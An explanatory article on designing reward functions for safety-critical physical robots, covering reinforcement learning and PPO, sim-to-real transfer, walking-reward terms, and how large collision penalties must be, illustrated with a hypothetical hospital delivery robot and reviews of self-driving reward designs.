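# Reward function design for safety-critical physical robots

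## How a robot learns from a reward, and why rare failures matter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number after each one, and shifts towards the actions that bring larger totals. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that policies learned in simulation have enabled four-legged robots to cross difficult terrain and racing drones to beat human champions. In each case, a person first had to write the reward function, the rule that produces the numbers. This rule is difficult to choose for a machine that can hurt someone, because training usually aims for a good average result, which can still include rare disasters.

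### Rewards, returns and policies

The state of the robot and its surroundings at any moment includes the robot's joint angles, its speed and the people around it. The robot senses only part of this state. Its policy turns what it senses into an action, such as a target speed for the wheels. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters.

After each action the reward function gives a reward, r. The return, G, adds these up over one run:

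G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The same policy produces different returns from run to run because floors vary and people move about. Its expected return, J = E[G], is the average return over all the runs it could produce. Standard reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the largest J.

The discount factor affects safety because it reduces the weight of later penalties. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that 0.97 worked well for plain walking and 0.99 for copying long human movements. A reward one hundred steps away keeps about 5% of its weight at 0.97 and 37% at 0.99. Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, use 0.99 for a wheeled robot with an arm, whose policy issues commands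 30 times a second. At that rate, a collision ten seconds ahead counts about a twentieth as much as a collision now, so even a large penalty can count for little when the robot takes the action that leads to it.

Real reward functions have several terms. The walking reward that Seo and colleagues use has fewer than ten, while earlier designs often had more than twenty. The simulated humanoid gains points for matching a commanded speed, lifting its feet properly and staying upright at each time step. It loses points for a leaning torso, crossed feet or jerky commands. A fall ends the run, so the robot loses the points it would have earned by staying upright, but there is no separate penalty for falling.

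To find a policy that scores well, many roboticists use a policy-gradient method, which nudges the network's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy, often in thousands of simulated copies at once, and record what happened.
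2. Estimate the advantage of each recorded action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines this as the expected return after taking the action minus the expected return from simply following the policy. A second network, the critic, supplies the baseline.
3. Change the parameters so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative advantage less so.
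4. Collect fresh runs with the new policy and start again.

The "proximal" part limits how far one cycle can move the policy. Write ρ for the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A for the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. The policy gains nothing further from making a good action more than 20% likelier in a single cycle. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 stood for a random policy and 1 for the best result. The clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version −0.39, largely because one task went badly wrong. Clipping protects the learning process from wild jumps. It has no bearing on whether the finished robot behaves cautiously around people.

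PPO became the standard method for training robots in simulation, and many software frameworks offer no other option. Seo and colleagues trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card using two alternatives that reuse old data, FastSAC and FastTD3. These methods reach a good policy sooner than PPO, but they still optimize average reward, so they treat rare failures the same way PPO does.

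### Training in simulation

Almost none of this trial and error happens on real legged robots. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous operation. The hardware would wear out, some falls would destroy it, and someone would have to stand by to pick it up. They also note that the disturbances that matter most for safety are so rare that a robot learning on hardware would seldom encounter them.

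Some robots do learn on hardware. *SEVI* (2026) describes a method for robots to learn manipulation tasks through physical contact. The paper warns that optimising return directly can produce unsafe interactions that need intervention, so its system includes a separate recovery policy that takes over when an action looks dangerous.

Engineers usually train a policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. Simulators get friction, contact, motor delays and battery voltage slightly wrong, a difference called the reality gap. A policy can score well by exploiting these errors, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring such a policy can endanger the robot and anyone near it. People are among the hardest things to simulate. Simulated humans mostly follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, so a policy may come to rely on courteous behavior that real pedestrians don't show.

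Domain randomisation is one of the most widely used remedies. Engineers draw new simulated conditions for each run, rather than relying on a single accurate simulator, so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) separates visual randomisation, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomisation, which varies properties such as mass, joint friction and contact forces. Seo and colleagues vary friction, body mass, motor-control settings and the delay before a command takes effect. They also shove the simulated humanoid every five to ten seconds, or every one to three seconds in the hardest setting. In that setting, PPO struggled, but the two newer methods still learned to walk.

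In symbols, if ξ is one draw of conditions from p, the distribution the engineers chose, the policy maximises the average of E[G | ξ] over p, so it is robust only on average. A wet floor that appears in one draw out of 10,000 has a weight of one ten-thousandth in that average, however badly the robot handles it, and a floor slicker than any in p has no weight.

### What makes a robot safety-critical

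A robot is safety-critical when people are within its reach, its failures may permanently harm them or the machine, and nobody can reset the scene and try again. In simulation, a robot that falls over starts again at once.

Legged robots are safety-critical because they are heavy and have to keep moving to stay up, so cutting the power may itself cause a fall. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes a humanoid that accidentally kicked a child during a martial arts display in China, without serious consequences. Robot arms are dangerous even though they are bolted down. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an incident register entry, describes a case from February 2019 in which an arm struck and injured a worker who had gone inside a machine to troubleshoot a laser. Drones cannot stop and switch off in mid-air. Cars carry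 passengers at speed among other people who never agreed to take part.

Small, slow robots can be safety-critical too. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot had misread the signal, and blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the lights (The Machine Record, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*). That explanation points to perception, and none of these accounts traces an injury to a reward function. The Tallinn case is still relevant to reward design because the braking hurt the passengers. A penalty triggered by contact with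 the robot would have counted one collision and missed up to nine injuries.

How often a robot fails depends as much on how many movements it makes as on how reliable it is. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, imagine a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time. It makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

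### A delivery robot with two routes

A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines between wards by one of two routes. The fast route earns 10 points and ends in a collision on 1 trip in 1,000, while the slow route earns 8 points and ends in a collision on 1 trip in 100,000. A collision subtracts a penalty weight of C points from the trip's reward. Each trip is one run, without discounting, so the expected return is 10 − C/1,000 for the fast route and 8 − C/100,000 for the slow one.

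Suppose that the designer sets C = 100, ten times the reward for a fast delivery.

| Route | Points per trip | Collisions | Expected return with C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 |
| Slow | 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 8 − 0.001 = 7.999 |

The fast route scores clearly higher than the slow one. In a hospital where the robots make 200 trips a day, taking the fast route leads to a collision every five days on average, compared with one every 500 days on the slow route.

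PPO would arrive at the same answer, and the advantages show why. Take a half-trained policy that picks each route half the time, so that its average return is about 8.95. Among 1,000 trips by the fast route, 999 return 10 points, which is 1.05 better than average, and one returns −90, which is about 99 worse. The collision has by far the largest effect of any single trip, but the advantages of the good trips total about 1,049 points, so the combined effect still pushes the policy towards the fast route.

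The danger of the slow route is hard to see even with a large amount of simulation. Groom and colleagues train with 4,096 simulations in parallel. If each made one trip by the slow route, roughly one batch in 25 would include a collision.

Few hospitals would accept a collision every five days to save some time, so something has gone wrong, but it is less clear what. Groom and colleagues blame the objective. They argue that standard training ignores the risk of catastrophic outcomes because it maximises expected return, and that this is unsafe in changing spaces shared with people. "Ignores" is a little strong, because the average does include the collision, at a thousandth of its 100-point penalty. One could equally say that the designer set the penalty too low. With C = 100, injuring a patient cancels out the reward for only ten fast deliveries. A penalty a little above 2,000 would make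 the robot choose the slow route.

But even with a larger C, training still averages over trips, so enough quick trips will make up for a collision at any finite penalty. Averaging also gives frequent scrapes and a rare catastrophe the same score whenever probability times penalty is equal. Someone who objects to that will want to change what training measures, for example by scoring a policy only on its worst runs, as conditional value-at-risk does. In this example, either raising C or changing the measure can make the slow route win, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether the fault lies in C or in the averaging.

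### Chance and lack of knowledge

The example also assumes that the designer knows the collision rates. In practice, a trip involves two kinds of uncertainty, and methods for guarding against rare failures differ in which kind they address.

Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world itself. Even if we knew the exact collision rate, we could not predict whether a visitor will step out of a doorway on the next trip. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, for instance about whether the rate is really 1 in 1,000. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) distinguishes the two by the effect of more data about the unknown quantity, which reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) gives physical examples of both. Which side a tossed block lands on is a matter of chance, but a robot that does not know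 the mass of a container can learn it by handling the container.

The boundary depends partly on what the robot measures. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, points out that chance that seems irreducible can shrink when a system observes more features. With a ceiling camera that shows what is round the corner, the delivery robot could predict some of what would otherwise be bad luck.

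Expected return does not distinguish a known collision rate from an uncertain one with the same average. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the fast corridor is harmless and that it causes a collision on 1 trip in 500. Their average estimate is still 1 in 1,000, and with C = 100 the route still scores 9.9. But because every trip uses the same corridor, the hospital's robots will either never collide there or face twice the estimated risk on every trip.

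A small trial would not settle which. A route with a true collision rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of no collisions in 1,000 trips. Comparing average scores helps even less. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in the real world. If the real corridor produced twice as many collisions as the simulated one, that gap would be 0.1 points out of 9.9, which a slightly slower lift could easily hide.

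## What changes when the reward must work on a physical robot

In a simulator, the reward function reads exact positions, speeds and contacts from memory. On a real robot, many of those numbers are missing or uncertain, and a policy that scores well can still burn out a motor. How much this matters depends on where the robot learns and where it works, and people often confuse three settings.

| Setting | Where the reward runs | What the reward must do |
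|---|---|---|
| Training and use in simulation | In the simulator | Rank policies correctly on the simulated task |
| Training in simulation, use on hardware | Usually only in the simulator | Produce behaviour that survives the reality gap and spares the machine and the people near it |
| Training on hardware | On the robot, from its sensors | All of the above, and also detect success and harm reliably while the robot is still learning |

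Most legged robots learn in simulation and are then used in the real world. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal this way in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy did not keep learning on the real robot, so the reward was needed only in simulation and could depend on quantities that the real robot could not sense.

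Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a set of policies in simulation, ranging from bold to cautious. A real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, then tried them on unfamiliar ground and within two minutes settled on the one with the best returns. This works only if the robot can calculate its reward from its own sensors.

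### Measuring success and harm

Rudin and colleagues penalise contact at the robot's knees and shanks as a collision, and treat contact at its body as a crash. Their simulator provides both signals directly, but a real robot would have to infer a knee contact from its joint positions and motor currents. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a reward based on such privileged information will differ between simulation and reality. The simulator's contact signals also only approximate real contact, because it usually checks for contact between simplified shapes at discrete moments.

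Success can be just as hard to detect. A simulator can check that a pin is in its hole by comparing two positions. For real pins and 4 mm holes, *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that combines a camera's view of the pin tip, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the contact force. Its test for a zip tie uses two camera views, because from a single angle a strap can seem to pass through the head when it does not.

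Because harm is rarer than success, errors in measuring it are more serious. If the bumper on the hospital delivery robot misses half of all collisions, the average penalty per collision falls to C/2, so C must rise from about 2,000 to about 4,000 for the slow route to score higher.

Suppose the bumper also gives false alarms, reporting a collision on 1 trip in 200 when nothing has happened. With 200 trips a day, that is one false alarm a day. The fast route would have about five false alarms for every real collision, and the slow route about 500. False alarms lower the average score of both routes equally, so the ranking doesn't change, but a robot learning from these reports would have great difficulty telling which route is safer.

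### Failures as training data

To train their final policy, Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots over 1,500 policy updates of 98,304 time steps each. At 50 time steps a second, this comes to about 34 days of walking, which took less than 20 minutes to simulate, with no limit on how often the robots could fall.

A real robot cannot fall as freely as a simulated one. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues taught a real four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk. To protect the hardware, they designed their algorithm to need few trials. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) reduced the learning time to 20 minutes, about 1/2,500 of the simulated experience that Rudin and colleagues used. Learning from so little data means fewer falls, but it also leaves even fewer examples of rare failures.

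Even taking measurements can damage hardware. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) tested a single motor by making it swing an added weight, and a lever snapped in one trial. They did not run their most abrupt test movements on the larger robots, to avoid wearing out the transmissions.

A robot could instead learn from records of past operation. But *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) points out that safety violations will probably be very rare in such logs. The hospital's robots would make 73,000 trips a year on the slow route, yet there is a 48% chance that a year's log would contain no collision, and therefore no example of what to avoid.

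### What the simulator leaves out

The worst 1% of simulated runs can include only events that engineers programmed the simulator to produce. Simulators typically leave out worn gears and the effects of heat on motors, sensors and batteries, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. Simulated people follow simple rules, so a simulated corridor may have no child who jumps in front of the robot to see whether it stops, and no patient who grabs it for support. Raising the penalty for a collision does not prepare the robot for events that never occur in training.

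Some of these omissions matter most in an emergency. When motors draw a lot of current, the battery's voltage drops, and so does the motors' maximum torque. The robot is therefore likely to run short of torque during sudden, hard movements, such as catching itself after a stumble, rather than during ordinary walking. A related limit slowed Bjelonic and colleagues' ANYmal, which reached about 4 metres per second in simulation but only about 3 on hardware, where the battery could supply at most 32 amperes.

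Sensor noise causes a similar problem. Many simulators add a fresh random error to each reading, but real errors depend on lighting, motion and surfaces, and tend to persist from one reading to the next. Suppose a camera fails to detect a person in 1 reading out of 10. The chance of ten misses in a row is 1 in 10 billion if the errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they come from glare that lasts for the whole approach. The lighting that Starship blamed for the Tallinn collision would cause this kind of lasting error.

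Designers sometimes accept lower performance to cope with these differences. Rudin and colleagues' physical ANYmal robot mapped the ground from laser scans, and errors in the map made the robot less robust, mainly at high speed. They therefore limited its commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

### A walking reward, term by term

Rudin and colleagues published a reward with nine terms, and later work has reused its general form. The table lists their weights for ANYmal beside those Zeng and Dixit used for the Go2. A minus sign marks a penalty.

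| Term | What it measures | ANYmal | Go2 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | Closeness to the commanded speed | 1 | 1.5 | Task |
| Turning speed | Closeness to the commanded rate | 0.5 | 0.75 | Task |
| Vertical speed | Square of up-and-down speed | −4 | −1 | Steady body |
| Rolling and pitching | Square of the rotation rate | −0.05 | −0.05 | Steady body |
| Tilt | Square of the lean | none | −2 | Steady body |
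| Joint motion | Squared joint acceleration (for ANYmal, also speed) | −0.001 | −0.00000025 | Hardware and transfer |
| Joint torque | Squared torque | −0.00002 | −0.0002 | Hardware |
| Action rate | Squared change in commands | −0.25 | −0.05 | Hardware and transfer |
| Collisions | Number of unwanted contacts | −0.001 | none | Hardware |
| Foot air time | Time each foot is off the ground, minus half a second | 2 | 0.35 | Longer steps |

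For ANYmal, each weight is also multiplied by the time step, 0.02 seconds. "Closeness" is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error. It equals 1 when the robot matches the command exactly and 0.37 when it is off by half a metre per second.

Rudin and colleagues say that they penalise torque, joint acceleration, changes in command and collisions to get smoother, more natural motion. On a physical robot these penalties also protect the machine. The torque term is a good example. Bjelonic and colleagues give the heat produced in a motor's windings as

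P = τ²R / (r²k²),

where τ is the joint torque, R the resistance of the windings, r the gear ratio and k the motor constant. Penalising squared torque therefore penalises heat, which does no harm to a simulated motor.

The action-rate term helps a policy transfer from simulation to a physical robot. Most simulators assume that a motor produces the requested torque instantly, so a policy can succeed in simulation with commands that change abruptly about 50 times a second. A real motor lags behind these commands, so the robot may shake or lose its balance.

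Other designers add reward terms that discourage hard impacts. Bjelonic and colleagues penalise the speed of a foot as it lands, to reduce gear wear and noise. Menlo's documentation for a pair of robot legs, *reinforcement learning reward design*, describes a penalty on ground forces above about 350 newtons, partly to protect the real robot from impacts.

Setting the reward weights takes trial and error. Before tuning, Rudin and colleagues' policies often dragged a leg or carried the body too high or too low. When they moved to other robots, they reduced the torque penalty for the smaller Unitree A1, and the two-legged Cassie needed an extra reward for standing on one foot.

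The published weights also penalize collisions surprisingly little. An ANYmal that follows its commands perfectly earns 0.03 points per time step from the two task terms. A knee contact subtracts 0.00002 points, or one 1,500th as much. A fall ends the run, so the robot loses up to 3 points of future task reward at the discount factor of 0.99 that Rudin and colleagues used. In this design, therefore, mainly the end of the run discourages falling, and the collision penalty has almost no effect.

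Bjelonic and colleagues, from the same university, used a reward that subtracts 1 point for a collision and gives at most 0.4 points per step for perfect tracking. Relative to the task reward, their collision penalty is 3,750 times larger than the other paper's. Both designs produced robots that walk. Neither paper relates its penalty to the cost of a repair, and neither reward has a term that refers to people.

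### Resets and the end of a run

A simulated ANYmal robot restarts when its body touches the ground or after 20 seconds. A fall should end the robot's future reward, but the time limit exists only for the engineers' convenience. If the critic treated both alike, it would underestimate the future reward from good walking. Rudin and colleagues therefore add the critic's estimate of future reward when time runs out, which raised total reward by roughly 10% to 20%.

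Ending a run at a fall can also backfire. If the penalties outweigh the rewards early in training, the robot loses points with every further time step and gets the best return by falling over immediately. Seo and colleagues counter this by rewarding their humanoids for staying upright, and by starting with small penalties that increase as the robots learn to stay up for longer. Bjelonic and colleagues also phase in their energy and landing penalties, which typically reach half strength after 500 rounds of training, because large penalties at the start can prevent the robot from finding a gait at all. Weak early penalties are harmless in simulation, but on hardware they would do the least to discourage wear on the gears when the robot is clumsiest.

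Resetting a physical robot between trials takes work. A simulator can start an object at an exact position and speed, which is often impossible in reality. Someone has to carry the robot back to the start, or engineers have to build a routine that restores the scene.

Some accidents cause harm that a reset can't undo, and ending the run doesn't penalize the robot enough for such accidents. If a collision only ended the hospital robot's trip, the robot would lose at most the 10 points for that delivery, which is far too little to change its route.

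### Learning on the real machine

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues drew up an influential list of these difficulties in 2019. They named nine challenges for reinforcement learning outside the laboratory:

1. learning from fixed logs of another controller's behaviour
2. learning on the real system from few samples
3. handling many continuous measurements and actions
4. respecting safety constraints
5. coping with things the system cannot observe, or that change over time
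6. working with rewards that are unspecified, have several goals or must account for risk
7. explaining the policy to the people who operate the system
8. choosing actions fast enough
9. coping with delays in sensors, motors or rewards

A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), defined the challenges formally and built them into a set of simulated test tasks. The 2019 paper's claim that real systems rarely have a good simulator has dated, because simulators are now good enough to train most walking robots. Its remarks on rewards have held up better. It observes that when a system is trained to improve one measure, its owners discover others they also care about. It recommends reporting each part of the reward separately, since a single total can hide a bad trade-off. In its example, a safety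 rule encourages a simulated humanoid to fall on its pelvis, so how it falls matters as well as whether it falls.

SEVI is one of several recent systems that learn on hardware. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. The car started with a policy learned from recordings of real driving, then improved through its own attempts. A cost signal, separate from the reward, measured harm as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a crash that stops the car counts four times as much at twice the speed. This measure is more informative than a count of collisions, but the set-up relied on a motion-capture system, which a hospital corridor would not normally have. Vignola and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs manual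 resets, which are difficult in practice.

ENPIRE, from June 2026, automates much of the work people do around experiments on physical robots. It uses coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, on up to eight stations with two robot arms each.

In the first, a person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and states how accurate and how fast the success test must be. The agent then writes a program that gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For the zip tie, the test had to run within 150 milliseconds. The agent could study its mistakes on a separate set of labelled examples, but could not train on them or change how they were scored. The agent also writes the reset routines, which can put the robot directly at the hardest part of the task.

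In the second stage, the agents try to raise the success rate by changing the policy and the way it learns. They can no longer edit the success test, so they can't improve their score by making the test easier.

Most of the safety measures are outside the reward. A cap on gripper force means that a bad contact ends in a stall rather than a broken part. If an arm leaves its permitted region or exceeds a motion limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. Such a failure earns 0, the same as a harmless miss, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer the miss.

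Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting zip ties. Pin insertion reached a near-perfect success rate in about 40 minutes with eight robots, compared with more than an hour and a half with one. All three coding agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at it on real robots when they had to write the controller as ordinary code.

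These success rates also allow the robot eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot that failed more than half of them could still reach 99%. They are not independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and Xiao and colleagues reasonably count recovery as a skill. But this measure suits only tasks in which a failed attempt does little harm. It would wrongly count a delivery robot as successful if it hit a patient and then completed its trip.

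### Would a better simulator solve the problem?

Matching the simulator to the real robot's joints would help. The best evidence is PACE, a method from Bjelonic and colleagues. They hang a robot in the air, move its legs for about 20 seconds, and adjust roughly 49 simulator parameters until the simulated joints move like the real ones. They then train a policy without randomising the robot's own dynamics. On the real ANYmal, this policy walked forwards, while a policy trained without a motor model failed and a crane had to catch the robot.

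The more accurate simulator also allowed a simpler reward with four terms: following commands, energy use, collisions and landing speed. It has no separate penalties on joint acceleration and action rate, which suggests that some terms in older rewards compensated for simulator errors. But Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten terms without this kind of fitting, so better simulation may not be the whole explanation.

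A better simulator would remove the problem entirely only if it stayed accurate, which is doubtful. Bjelonic and colleagues list temperature and ageing among the limits of their method because both change the fitted values. Aljalbout and colleagues consider perfect accuracy impractical, and unnecessary for successful transfer if the policy can tolerate the differences between simulation and reality. However, a policy that tolerates ordinary differences may still fail in rare conditions.

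The simulator would also have to produce dangerous situations as often as they occur in the real world. Twenty seconds of leg movements in the air do not show how often a floor is wet or a visitor steps out of a doorway. Bjelonic and colleagues still had to vary the ground friction and push the simulated robot. Even with better physics, these frequencies have to come from observing the place where the robot will work, and the rarest events are the hardest to observe.

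Finally, the reward would already have to weight each outcome correctly. A perfect simulator of the hospital would reproduce both collision rates exactly, but a robot trained in it with C = 100 would still take the fast route. Similarly, PACE can predict how fast a foot will hit the ground, but the engineers still had to decide how many points to deduct for a hard landing.

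## How large a penalty for failure should be

With a penalty weight of C = 100 points per collision, the hospital robot takes the fast route. To find the weight at which it would switch, set the expected returns of the two routes equal:

10 − 0.001C = 8 − 0.00001C

C = 2 / (0.001 − 0.00001) ≈ 2,020

Above this break-even value, the slow route scores higher. The value is the extra reward per trip on the fast route divided by the extra collisions per trip, so it is measured in points per collision. A robot that takes the fast route 1,010 times instead of the slow one earns 2,020 extra points and causes, on average, one extra collision. A designer who sets C at 2,020 accepts that as an even trade. If each point stands for a minute saved, this treats one collision as equivalent to about 34 hours of delay.

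The break-even penalty depends on collision rates that the designer rarely knows. If the fast route caused a collision on only 1 trip in 2,000, the break-even penalty would be about 4,080. If instead the slow route were nearly as dangerous as the fast one, with a collision on 1 trip in 1,100, the break-even penalty would be 22,000.

It is tempting to skip this calculation and make the penalty enormous. The argument for doing so has three premises:

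1. Some finite penalty makes the safest policy also the one with the highest expected return.
2. The designer can find that penalty, or a number above it.
3. The robot can still learn its task under it.

### Whether such a penalty exists

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that designers should improve the reward instead of adding a separate cost signal. They derive a "minmax penalty", which the penalty for a failure must exceed:

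(Rmax − Rmin) × D / K

Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time to the end of a run, over all policies and starting points. K, the controllability, measures how much the robot's choices affect whether a run ends safely. For any two policies, there is a situation in which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and K is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies. It is 1 when every action has only one possible outcome, and it approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance.

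A hospital trip involves one decision, so D is 1. The rewards differ by 2 points and K is 0.00099, so the formula again gives 2,020.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any larger penalty, a policy that maximizes expected return also minimizes the probability of failure. A smaller penalty does not always make the best policy unsafe, although they state that it does. If the slow route earned 10 points and the fast one 8, the robot would take the slow route even with no penalty for failure.

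The proof applies only when returns are undiscounted, unsafe events end the run, and K is above zero. It treats all failures as equally bad, although the paper itself contrasts breaking a vase with hitting a baby. It also assumes that a robot that never finishes loses points without limit, so it does not cover a robot that can stay parked without penalty.

With discounting, the penalty must also make up for the delay before a failure. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider a robot that loses C points at every step after a failure. They show that the best policy avoids failure if

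C > (rmax − rmin) / γᴴ − rmax,

where rmax and rmin are again the largest and smallest rewards per step, and H is the number of steps within which a failure must follow once it has become unavoidable. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H is 10. If H is 300, or ten seconds for a robot that acts 30 times a second, C must exceed about 19. Even the larger number is modest because the result assumes that actions have certain outcomes. A bad action then leads to failure every time, and not once in 1,000 trips.

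The first premise therefore holds under the stated conditions, but a penalty this large can make the robot more cautious than anyone wants. Suppose the hospital has a third route that earns 1 point and ends in a collision on 1 trip in 200,000. Compared with the slow route, it earns 7 fewer points per trip and prevents one collision in every 200,000 trips, so the collision penalty C must exceed 1.4 million before the robot chooses it. At that penalty, both routes have an expected return of −6, and a robot that scores 0 for staying parked would never set out.

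### Finding the right price

D and K are hard to measure because they depend on every possible policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty during training, from the gap between the highest and lowest returns the critic has predicted. They set K to 1, and the estimate grows as the robot keeps failing. In a simulated navigation task, their policy failed far less often than three alternatives but earned lower returns. In the hospital, the estimate would start at about 10 points, roughly 200 times too low, and it would take further collisions to raise it.

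Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the penalties that designers choose in practice. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely, often writing to the authors for missing details. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return for a successful trip, a crash halfway to the destination and a car that stays parked.

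Seven of the nine reward functions scored crashing halfway along the route higher than staying parked. One of the seven gave a point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for total collision damage. On a 1 km route, the crash scored 501 and staying parked scored 0. Another of the seven came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be judged by real-world safety standards.

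The other two rewards ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each would accept. Let p be the probability of success and 1 − p the probability of a crash. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

They solve this for p and convert it to a distance:

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

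The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before the crash. In the worked example, success scores 10, parking −5 and a crash −10, so p is 0.25. On a 1 km route, driving would score better than parking as long as the car covered more than 0.83 km per collision.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of drunk 16–17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest allowed one collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of those teenagers.

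That reward was more lenient than it looked. A collision at the average speed in the tests lost the car about 2,300 points. But a car that stayed parked lost 120 points for wasting time, while one that completed a trip lost only about 31, so each successful trip was 89 points better than staying parked. About 25 successful trips of 40 metres each could therefore offset a crash.

These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But errors in those assumptions are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

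The same test shows that the hospital's break-even penalty is far too low for some purposes. With C = 2,020 and 0 points for staying parked, the reward favours operating a robot that collides on up to 1 fast trip in 202, or about once a day. The 2,020 figure is only useful for choosing between two routes. For the reward to favour parking any robot that collides more than once in 100,000 slow trips, the designer would need C = 8 × 100,000 = 800,000.

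Some driving research still uses small penalties for failure. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If those were the only terms and a parked car scored 0, setting off would have a higher expected reward than staying parked even if 3 in 5 trips ended in such a collision. The paper is about safe reinforcement learning, so this reward may not be its only safeguard.

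### Learning under a harsh penalty

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their own standard may hinder learning, because a harsh penalty may correctly teach a robot that it is not yet safe enough to drive. The robot then stops moving and never gets the practice it needs to improve. With C = 2,500, a half-trained hospital robot that collides on 1 trip in 50 averages −40 points on the fast route, so it scores better by staying parked.

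Large penalties also make returns noisier. The random variation that collisions add to the average return grows in proportion to the penalty C. With a penalty ten times larger, it takes about a hundred times as many trips to detect the same small improvement in ordinary driving. In simulations by Thomas and colleagues, a larger C led to fewer failures but slower learning.

Other experiments have produced robots that avoid the task. When *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty in a button-pressing task, an existing method learned to avoid the button, and its returns fell to nearly zero. *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour on a real robot arm that had to lift a bar from a moving conveyor. One comparison method kept away from the crowded area, but it still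 collided in two of ten trials and removed no bars in any of them.

One remedy is to penalise inaction or reward movement. *X-NavDP* (2026) penalises a robot that moves less than 0.2 metres in six seconds. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), an overcautious legged robot never crossed the terrain until its designers added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed. But this remedy also makes the reward favour riskier trips. If the hospital deducted 5 points when its robot stayed parked, then at C = 800,000 a slow trip would score better on average than staying parked at any collision risk below about 1 in 61,500, instead of 1 in 100,000.

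Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the robot improves. Because the small penalty is temporary, the final reward still expresses the designer's real tolerance for risk. They did not test this.

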